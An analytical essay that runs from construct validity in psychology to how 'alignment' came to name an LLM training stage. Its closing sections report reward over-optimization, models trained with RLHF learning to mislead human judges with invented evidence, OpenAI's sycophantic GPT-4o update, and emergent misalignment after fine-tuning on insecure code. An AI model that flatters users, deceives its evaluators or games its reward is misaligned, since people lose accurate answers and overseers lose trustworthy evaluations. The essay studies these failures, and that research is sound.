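A test can also turn out better than the judgement that psychologists first used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl call this the "bootstraps" effect and explain it with the thermometer. People got the idea of temperature from touching things that felt hotter or colder. A column of mercury rises when things feel hotter, but different observers also agree on its readings, and the readings reveal regularities that touch would miss, such as the nearly constant melting point of a given material. Physicists later used the motion of particles to explain why heat makes mercury expand. By then, if a metal railing felt colder than a wooden one but the thermometer showed the same temperature for both, people would trust the thermometer.

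They tell a similar story about the Binet scale, an early intelligence test. Psychologists first valued it because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements, and would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists looked for what might have held back the schoolwork or misled the teachers, such as poor study skills or the child's personality, rather than concluding that the test had failed.

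The thermometer is the more convincing case because physicists can explain in detail how heat moves the mercury, whereas Cronbach and Meehl don't explain in similar detail how intelligence produces answers on the Binet scale. Three teachers who see a child every day may well have noticed something that the test missed. Still, Cronbach and Meehl's view improves on Boring's definition, under which the judgments of competent army surgeons could not count against the tests. They let a score override a teacher's judgment because of the test's record, and if that record were bad enough, the score would no longer override it.

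### Agreement between different methods

In the anxiety example, the highest correlation was with another anxiety test. If both tests are questionnaires, some of the agreement may come from how people fill in questionnaires, since a person who tends to tick "yes" will do so on both. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a procedure for addressing this problem. They argued that every score reflects both a trait and a method, and that a psychologist who uses only one method can't separate the two.

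They asked for two sorts of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of traits that are supposed to differ. To get both, a psychologist measures at least two traits by at least two methods and compares all the correlations. The following figures come from a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey, who used classmates' ratings and a word-association test:

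| | Courtesy, by classmates | Honesty, by classmates | Courtesy, by word test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, by classmates | .74 | | |
| Courtesy, by word test | .13 | .14 | |
| Honesty, by word test | .06 | .12 | .27 |

If the ratings and the word test both measured courtesy, their courtesy scores should agree fairly well, but the correlation is only .13. The word test's courtesy score matches the classmates' ratings of honesty slightly better, at .14. The only high correlation is .74, between classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty, which suggests that children who liked someone rated them well on everything. The word test may explain most of the lack of agreement, because its courtesy scores had a reliability of only .28 and so were too inconsistent to agree closely with any other measure.

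A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with a test of something else. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test was supposed to measure an ability distinct from ordinary intelligence. In R. L. Thorndike's 1936 data, its sense-of-humour section correlated .48 with a comprehension section from a general test of mental alertness, but only .30 and .31 with two other sections of its own test. Thorndike's results did not support treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

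Campbell and Fiske called their approach "multiple operationalism" and noted that it departs from Bridgman's rule of one concept for each procedure. They thought a concept was best represented by what several independent measures of it share with one another but not with measures of other things. If two methods disagree, it may be that neither measures the trait, that only one does, or that there is no single trait to measure. Even low correlations with two other traits show only that a measure differs from those two, and someone may later find a third that it can't be told apart from.

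### Covering too little or picking up something else

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) identified two major threats to construct validity and thought that both are present in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores, as in Campbell and Fiske's method effects. Sweating palms would have both problems as a measure of anxiety, because some people worry without sweating and others sweat only because they are hot.

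Irrelevant influences can lower or raise scores. A history exam with long, difficult passages gives weak readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves. A reading test gives pupils who already know the passage higher marks than they deserve, and a sight-reading test does the same for a musician who has practised the piece.

What counts as irrelevant depends on what the tester wants to know. If the history exam is used only to choose people for a job that involves a lot of reading, its difficult passages may do no harm. Messick calls the question "tricky and contentious". His example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which would be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of "mathematical power", a broader goal that American mathematics teachers had adopted. Two people could therefore agree about everything that affects a score and still disagree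 about whether the test is valid.

### Whether the attribute has to exist

Messick treated validity as an overall judgement about how well evidence supports the interpretation and use of scores, and he included the social consequences of using them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer qualifies because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. If social intelligence does not exist, no test of it is valid, whatever its scores correlate with. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, describes the disagreement as being about whether validity is a property of instruments or of inferences.

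The objection to relying on correlations is a good one. Thunder and lightning are almost perfectly correlated, but a microphone that records thunder doesn't measure the brightness of lightning. Networks as loose as those in psychology also fit too many attributes. An attribute that goes with sweating, tenseness and poor thinking under shock could be anxiety, fear of pain or a general sensitivity to stress. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how an attribute produces scores rather than how it relates to other attributes. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, a recent article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, also argues for moving away from nomological networks and for evaluating psychological theories by how well they explain.

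One can accept Borsboom and colleagues' definition and still object that it doesn't say how to find out whether a test meets it. Nobody can see anxiety, so psychologists need the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl described to infer that it exists and affects scores. The two accounts are also closer than they look. Cronbach and Meehl asked which constructs "account for variance in test performance", and Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, takes their definition of a construct to mean that the attribute causes the scores. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended watching people take a test. If students who do badly in mathematics turn out to be misreading the questions, their low scores are not good evidence that they are weak at mathematics.

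The causal definition, taken literally, also counts too many measures as valid. Suppose anxiety has a small effect on a questionnaire's scores and reading ability has a large one. The questionnaire would count as a valid measure of anxiety, although it would be a bad way to find anxious people. Psychologists would still need to know how much of the variation in scores comes from anxiety, as Cronbach and Meehl wanted. The philosopher Larroulet Philippi questions the account's idea that an instrument is valid or invalid regardless of context. A mathematics exam in English may mainly reflect mathematical ability in one classroom and knowledge of English in another.

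### How often psychologists do the validation

Schimmack's main complaint is that psychologists have adopted the term "construct validity" without doing the research needed to establish it. His example is hair length as a measure of intelligence. Researchers could measure it accurately and would repeatedly find that women score higher than men, but they would be wrong to conclude that women are more intelligent. He cites a 2017 review by Flake, Pek and Hehman, which found that reliability is often the only evidence researchers offer for validity, even though a measure as invalid as hair length would also be highly reliable.

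Researchers who have compared several methods have found modest validity. Schimmack estimates that about 30% to 50% of the variation in rating scales is valid. He also examines parents' and teachers' ratings of children on a checklist for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Mothers' ratings of whether a child was organized correlated .44 with fathers' ratings of the same item and .49 with fathers' ratings of whether the child listened. After he used a statistical model to separate out the raters' individual errors, the two supposed symptoms correlated .99, so these ratings are no good reason to treat them as distinct.

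Schimmack thinks one reason for the neglect is that the true figures would be embarrassing. Another is the effort required, since estimating each method's validity takes at least three independent methods. The inventor of a popular test also has much more to gain from weak evidence than from strict checking. Campbell and Fiske's matrix remains highly cited, as Marsh and colleagues note, but citing it takes much less work than measuring everything three times. In January 2025 Schimmack added a note to *Most published psychological measures are unvalid*, the 2019 blog post from which his article grew, saying that most psychologists were still ignoring the problem.

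The measurement theorist Michael Kane gives a more sympathetic explanation. He would like psychologists to validate tests against a strong theory, but thinks that "in most areas of research, the required theory is lacking". Schimmack replies that researchers in industrial psychology have estimated validity with only rudimentary theories. He seems right that a rough estimate is better than none. But his estimate of 30% to 50% assumes that agreement between independent raters reflects the trait itself, and parents who talk to each other about their child may share the same mistakes.

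## How alignment came to name a training stage as well as a goal, 2014 to 2026

Cronbach and Meehl warned that two psychologists who use one word for different things can't settle their disagreement with more data until each explains what they mean by the word. Researchers who wrote about AI alignment in the 2010s did explain what they meant, and their best-known definitions describe how an AI system should turn out without mentioning how to train it.

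### Definitions that state a goal

One of the earliest definitions came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of AI smarter than people. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the blog post that announced their agenda that December, uses the same definition. In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein extended the benefit to all sentient beings, because they didn't want humans to gain at the expense of animals or any sentient machines people might build.

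Soares and Fallenstein thought that good test results were not enough to establish confidence that a system was aligned. They cited a 2002 experiment in which a search algorithm was meant to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The device passed the test but presumably would have stopped working in an empty room. They wanted a formal understanding of why a very capable system would behave well in untested situations.

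The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in an essay for Edge, an online magazine, that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". AI researchers had worked hard on machines that maximize whatever goal someone gives them, but a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips may be brilliant at it and still decide to use up everything else. Russell wanted a machine's goal to be "well aligned with human values". As "one possibility", he suggested that a household robot could learn them by watching its owner make coffee in the morning. This would teach it to help people who want coffee, not to want coffee itself. An open letter he drafted in January 2015, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), is blunter: "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

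In 2018 Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of training AI on human feedback, proposed a narrower definition, which researchers now call intent alignment. An AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Suppose an AI buys apples for its owner because it believes he likes them, but he prefers oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned because it was trying to please its owner and only lacked a fact about him. Critics replied that a well-meaning AI could still do great damage, for instance by changing people's values in ways they would regret, and that the narrow definition makes these problems look less urgent than they are.

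Christiano also warned against inferring an AI's motives from the objective its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but most people are not trying to have as many children as they can. If he is right, someone could know every detail of a model's training and still not know whether it is aligned in his sense.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". They judged agents by their behaviour, so buying the wrong fruit would count against the AI. They set aside whose intentions should count because they thought their approach would work for any user who supplied enough feedback.

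That approach was reward modelling, which developers later used in RLHF for language models. But Leike and colleagues distinguished the method from the goal. They wrote that success was "not guaranteed" and that nobody should treat their proposal as "a plan that, when executed, achieves agent alignment". They also discussed several ways developers could tell whether an agent was aligned, including testing it and studying its inner workings.

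Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, showed how much phrases like "what we want" leave open. Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, distinguished six things an AI could be aligned with. Suppose a man who gambles too much asks an assistant for the best odds on tonight's match:

| The AI aligns with | What it might do for the gambler | A problem Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
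| Instructions | List the highest odds anywhere, even at a site that never pays out | People don't want an AI to take them literally |
| Expressed intentions | Find the highest odds at a bookmaker that pays | The intention may be harmful or misinformed |
| Revealed preferences | Offer him another bet after each loss, because that is when he bets most | People often choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | Do what he would ask for if he knew how much he will lose | Informed people can still want to hurt themselves or others |
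| Interests | Steer him away from betting | Something can be in a person's interest and still be wrong, such as theft |
| Values | Also take into account the rent he owes | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Gabriel preferred the last option, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. Some researchers had hoped to avoid this choice by having an AI learn from a moral expert, or from data about how large numbers of people behave. Gabriel replied that neither method would settle what the AI ought to be taught, because someone would still have to pick the expert or decide whose behaviour to include, and people's existing choices could be mistaken.

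He did think the method might affect the goal in one way. Reinforcement learning maximizes a total, so it may be easier to train an AI to follow a theory such as utilitarianism, which also maximizes a total, than to respect rights that no total can override. This is a good reason to care about training methods, but asking which goals a method can reach only makes sense if the goals are separate from the method.

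A year later, Askell and colleagues defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. In an appendix, they described alignment more generally as roughly the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same way. They noted that this leaves some questions open, such as whether the ranking should follow people's preferences or their well-being, and whether AI systems should be aligned to users, developers or humanity. They thought it very likely that no AI could be fully aligned with two people at once, because any two people have some conflicting desires. They also said they were not claiming to have built a helpful, honest and harmless model.

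These definitions differ on the apples and the gambler. But under all of them, an AI can go through its developers' best training and still not be aligned.

### InstructGPT's goal and results

Ouyang and colleagues took their goal from this work. They cited Leike and colleagues on the user's intention and borrowed the three criteria of Askell and colleagues. They described large language models such as OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 as "not aligned with their users" because the models often wrote text that was untruthful, toxic or unhelpful.

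They trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, using the sequence of demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning described in the first section. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website, and more than 96% of the data was in English. For the main test, the team of about 40 contractors compared how the models answered prompts from customers who had not contributed to the training data.

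These labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with good examples. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 with more than 100 times as many parameters. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

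The labellers who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, so the models might only have learned the tastes of those 40 people. To check this, OpenAI hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. That is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the original labellers. But OpenAI hired the second group through the same firms and gave them the same kind of comparison to make, so they would probably have missed any mistake that most such labellers make.

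Other measures improved less, or not at all. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but without that instruction it had no advantage. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of bias. When the researchers told both models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic.

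The criteria conflict in this last result. The user asked for biased text, so InstructGPT did well at following the user's intention but badly at avoiding harm. It also did what the training had rewarded, since labellers had put helpfulness first at that stage. Ouyang and colleagues thought this tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

The InstructGPT team had trouble measuring harm. They first asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it took too much guesswork about how customers would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. These questions clearly risk what Messick called construct underrepresentation, where a measure misses part of what it is meant to capture, since a polite answer can still get someone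 hurt.

Some of the models' mistakes may have come from the training data and the labellers' instructions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that some experts believe it helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspected the training data contained too few questions with false premises. They also thought the models hedged too much on simple questions partly because they had told labellers to reward humility.

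In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of its labellers, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and of the researchers who wrote the labellers' instructions. Customers also influenced the model through the prompts they sent, and OpenAI had chosen those customers from a waiting list that started with its own employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups were the right people to ask, and they described the models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe".

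### The procedure takes the name of the goal

Ouyang and colleagues also used "alignment" for the work they had done, calling it their "alignment procedure" and "alignment techniques". They reported that the training made the model worse at some other tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and translating French. They called this loss an "alignment tax", a term Askell and colleagues had used in 2021. Mixing some pretraining into the reinforcement learning removed most of the loss. They worried that such a tax would encourage people to use "models that are unaligned but more capable on these tasks".

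Garages also use "alignment" for both a procedure and its goal, so a customer who has paid for a wheel alignment can still complain that the wheels aren't aligned.

It was natural for the InstructGPT researchers to call their training alignment, since their paper was a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team. They acknowledged in a footnote that companies already commonly fine-tuned models on human data. They distinguished their own work by its purpose, which was to advance "the alignment of general-purpose ML models" rather than to get a model that suited a particular company's business. A procedure-based definition would not make that distinction, because the same training would count as alignment whatever the developer's purpose.

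On this reading, Ouyang and colleagues used "alignment" as a name for their training and gave evidence that the training helps, but they did not define alignment as that training. If they had, they could have called InstructGPT aligned as soon as the training ended, and the section on whose preferences it had learned would have been irrelevant.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) distinguishes more clearly between alignment as a kind of training and alignment as a goal. The researchers wrote of "alignment-related training", and argued that developers could combine it with training in specialized skills "without compromising either alignment or performance". The second phrase treats alignment as something a model can lose through training. They also used RLHF to train some models only for helpfulness, and people found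 it far easier to provoke harmful answers from these than from models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Since all of these models had been through RLHF, knowing that a model had been trained this way was not enough to tell whether it would give harmful answers.

### How other researchers used the label in 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, other groups tried to get similar results with less money. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how little training would be enough by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

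Zhou and colleagues explained this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, "while alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. Only training can teach a model a format, so "alignment" here must mean the training. They also called their 1,000 examples an "alignment training set" and RLHF "a supposedly superior alignment method".

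LIMA's own results count against the hypothesis if "alignment" means the goal, because the hypothesis would then be that a model does what people want once it has learned the right format. Only 13 of the training prompts were at all toxic or malevolent. In a test on 30 sensitive prompts, the model answered 80% safely, but although it had learned to answer like a helpful assistant, it gave unsafe answers to four of the ten prompts with malicious intent.

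A later experiment gave another reason to interpret the hypothesis cautiously. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as school mathematics. The models trained on a single task did much better on that task. The paper called LIMA's kind of training "general-purpose chatbot style alignment", a very different use of the word from MIRI's, which referred to beneficial goals.

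*Llama 2*, by Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (2023), describes how developers pretrain a model on a large body of text, "followed by alignment with human preferences via techniques such as" RLHF. Alignment is a step in this sequence, but it is still alignment with human preferences, and RLHF is one way to achieve it. The paper also describes its chat models as the result of "iterative applications of alignment techniques", including instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on requests and answers).

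Touvron and colleagues did not assume that the techniques guaranteed the result. They then had people check the chat models' answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts for safety violations, and they advised developers to run their own safety tests before using the models. They also delayed the release of a 34-billion-parameter version they had already trained, because they had not had time to red-team it sufficiently, that is, to try to provoke harmful answers.

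*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) extended the term "aligned" to a model trained without human annotation. The team, at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, wanted to make "an aligned version of Mistral-7B", a small open model. They first trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5, then applied DPO to pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. A typical training run took two to four hours.

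Their results table has a column headed "Align", which lists each model's training method. Beside it are scores from MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks a model's answers from 1 to 10. Some of the rows, with the methods spelled out, are:

| Model | Parameters | "Align" | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-α | 7 billion | Fine-tuning on another model's answers | 2.75 |
| Zephyr | 7 billion | DPO on another model's preferences | 7.34 |
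| Vicuna v1.3 | 33 billion | Fine-tuning on another model's answers | 7.12 |
| WizardLM v1.0 | 70 billion | Fine-tuning on another model's answers | 7.71 |
| Llama2-Chat | 70 billion | RLHF | 6.86 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | RLHF | 8.99 |

The "Align" column is a poor guide to the scores. Models fine-tuned on another model's answers scored from 2.75 to 7.71, and one of the two RLHF models scored lower than Vicuna, which had no RLHF. Size and starting model explain part of this range, but a definition that mentions only the procedure omits both of them too.

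Tunstall and colleagues also used the word in two ways without saying so. In their abstract, they wrote that models that have only been fine-tuned on another model's answers "are unaligned, i.e. they do not respond well to natural prompts", which is a judgement about behaviour. In the results table, they listed the same fine-tuning under "Align", a column that records how developers trained each model.

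The scores have a weakness as evidence that DPO produces alignment, one that Campbell and Fiske would have recognized. GPT-4 both rated the answers used to train Zephyr and graded the test, so Zephyr's 7.34 may partly reflect how well it had learned to give the kind of answer GPT-4 rates highly. Tunstall and colleagues noted that such scores correlate closely with human ratings, which makes this less worrying. They also said they were concerned with helpfulness and had not considered whether the model gives harmful answers or illegal advice. Their "aligned version" is therefore aligned in a much narrower sense than Askell and colleagues meant.

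### Which training earns the label

By this time, researchers often contrasted "base" models, which have only been pretrained, with "aligned" ones, but they didn't agree on which training turns one into the other. *IterAlign* (2024) describes Vicuna as fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations shared by users "while not being aligned using RLHF". Tunstall and colleagues had put that fine-tuning in the "Align" column of their table. The phrase in *IterAlign* doesn't rule out that Vicuna was aligned in some other way. But a reader would probably take it to mean that Vicuna isn't an aligned model, while the table indicates that it is, even though both describe its training in much the same way.

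The word "alignment" also entered the name of a family of algorithms, direct alignment algorithms, which Lambert defines as the methods descended from DPO. The name still appeared in the title of a 2025 paper, *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

A direct alignment algorithm is defined by the form of its loss. Suppose a careless engineer swaps the columns of preferred and rejected answers before training. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to give the answers that people disliked, including false flattery if they disliked that. It is still a direct alignment algorithm, and its code has no fault. Nobody who uses the name would conclude that the resulting model is aligned, so the name can't imply a definition of alignment.

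A procedure-based definition would be most likely to appear in surveys and textbooks, since their writers have to explain the word to newcomers. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) comes closest to giving one. Under the heading "Alignment-tuning", it says that alignment "involves" getting models to produce unexpected responses and then "updating their parameters to avoid such responses". The preceding sentence states the purpose, which is to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Without that sentence, the passage would describe alignment as an activity and give no standard for whether it has worked. The passage as a whole is better read as hastily naming the training after its aim.

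*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) also has a heading for "Alignment Tuning", with RLHF as the example. Supervised fine-tuning has a separate heading, although the text also describes it as a strategy for aligning models with human values. The survey adds that RLHF "has shown effectiveness" in alignment. This empirical claim would be empty if alignment just meant having been through RLHF, because then RLHF could not have turned out to be ineffective.

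### Alignment within post-training, 2024 to 2026

The older use continued alongside the new one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks "alignment with what?" and lists much the same options as Gabriel had. It observes that developers rely heavily on human preferences, but reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences "are not sufficient for robust value alignment". For instance, a person may click on a link without benefiting from it, and a model that learns from the click will offer similar links. On this view, current training is an attempt at alignment that may be aimed at the wrong thing.

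Newer textbooks use "alignment" in both senses. *Foundations of Large Language Models* introduces alignment as the problem of guiding models towards human values and expectations, which it calls difficult because these are "diverse and shifting". It then presents supervised fine-tuning and RLHF as ways to address the problem, and describes feedback as a means to "superior alignment". If one trained model can be better aligned than another, alignment cannot mean having gone through the training.

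Researchers still use "alignment" as the name of a stage in 2026, but it can cover less than it used to. In the open model Apertus, the "final alignment stage" is only the last step of post-training, although many researchers in 2023 would have called the earlier steps "alignment" too. Both this phrase and the "Alignment Stage" chapter of *Beyond the Black Box* name a stage without committing their writers to anything beyond the name. By contrast, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, describes what Zhou and colleagues did in *LIMA* as fine-tuning and uses "alignment" only when giving the method's title.

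Lambert's textbook uses the wider term post-training instead. He recalls that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase when many companies doubted that they needed RLHF. People who said this were claiming that instruction tuning alone would achieve their goal. The goal may have been modest, such as making a model that chats like ChatGPT, but the claim could still turn out to be false.

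Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. He describes preference fine-tuning as the stage "where we align to human preferences", and the reinforcement learning stage as a way to improve performance in areas such as mathematics. These terms are more useful than those of 2023 because a developer can say that a model has been through post-training without seeming to say how well it behaves. But Lambert, who also helped develop Zephyr, still uses the older label in a chapter on direct alignment algorithms.

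When he lists the early uses of RLHF, though, he puts quotation marks around "alignment" but not around summarization or following instructions. He also calls a reward model "at best a proxy objective", meaning a stand-in for what developers want. Over-optimization happens when training pushes a model too far towards such a stand-in, and his chapter on it includes a section on misalignment and the role of RLHF.

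## Training that succeeds while the goal goes unmet: evidence from 2022 to 2026

More of the same training can make a model's answers worse while every number the developer is training on improves. Lambert's textbook describes this as over-optimization, and OpenAI researchers measured it in 2022, the year the company released InstructGPT. This is evidence against defining alignment as having been through the training, because under that definition more of the same training could never make a model less aligned.

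### How optimizing a proxy can backfire

A reward model only predicts which answers labellers would choose, and its predictions contain errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens as developers push harder for high scores from such a model. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used its "gold" scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of these pairs. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and checked the gold scores of those answers.

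The simplest way to optimize is best-of-$n$ sampling. The language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As $n$ grows, the chosen answers move further from what the model would usually say. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Gao and colleagues wrote $d$ for the square root of this divergence, and set the average score of the starting model to zero. The gold score, which stands for the true reward, then closely followed the formula

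$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which answers improve at first, and $\beta$ determines how soon the improvement stops and reverses. Both depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives these values:

| Answers to choose from ($n$) | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
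| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| about 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5. When $d$ reaches 10, the answers are no better than before optimization. The proxy score keeps rising. It grew roughly in proportion to $d$ at high divergences, so it would about double between those two points. A developer who watched only the proxy would think training was going very well.

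The last two rows illustrate the shape of the curve, since nobody can sample 200 billion answers to a prompt, and the largest experiment used 60,000. The coefficients in the table are also made up, but in the experiments the gold score did rise and then fall within the range that Gao and colleagues tested. They found the same rise and fall with reinforcement learning, where the formula is $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$.

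Larger reward models and more comparisons helped. The penalty for moving away from the starting model gave no benefit beyond what stopping the training earlier would have given, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

The gold model was itself an imitation of labellers, so these experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the gold model it imitates. They can't detect cases where the gold model gives a bad answer a high score.

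Later work also found over-optimization in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies theoretically how far a model can safely move from its starting point, given the amount of preference data used to learn the reward.

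All the models along one of these curves went through the same kind of procedure. Someone could define an aligned model as one whose developer stopped at the peak, but finding the peak requires some other measure of whether the answers are good, because the proxy score never falls.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

Human judges make mistakes, so a model might also learn to win their approval with wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known correct answers.

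In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to read the argument, consult the story and decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten university students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

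Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made people approve of a model's work more often, by 14.3 percentage points for programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for answers about stories, depending on the reward model. But the work was hardly more likely to be correct. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF with a reward model made for that task, people accepted 41.0% of its answers before the training and 65.1% after it. The model had learned to invent evidence, or to quote only what supported its choice. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tend to write.

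There is good reason to distrust the size of these effects. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found that the code cut the stories very short during training. In about 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it couldn't reward correct answers, and the language model could raise its score only by arguing more plausibly.

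Chandna and colleagues restored the stories, switched to a newer model that could read them in full, and had it reason before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and reward hacking (raising the score without doing what the score was meant to encourage) no longer occurred. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. The reward hacking didn't return, so the cuts alone can't explain the original result.

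Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three original setups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. The original study's first author told them that withholding the story from the reward model was deliberate, because judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the original study shows how strong the effect is in practice, and their doubt seems justified.

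The correction doesn't support a procedure-based definition, though. Both teams applied RLHF to the same task, but one produced a model that was better at defending wrong answers, and the other produced a model that was right much more often. The difference came from details such as whether the model could read the story.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

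A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

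The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the good results. It later called this "the wrong call", added tests for sycophancy, and said it would hold back future releases over problems with a model's behaviour even if the numbers looked good.

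This was OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it had made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Both the version OpenAI withdrew and the version it restored were trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with a mixture of rewards. OpenAI knew which one to keep from how the models treated people and from its own published description of the behaviour it wanted, which discourages sycophancy.

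### Fine-tuning on one task that changes everything else

In the cases so far, developers or researchers rewarded the wrong thing. But fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already post-trained, on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

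A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code did so more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, it also sometimes praised Nazi ideology, gave harmful advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. GPT-4.1, a later model, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time after the same training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

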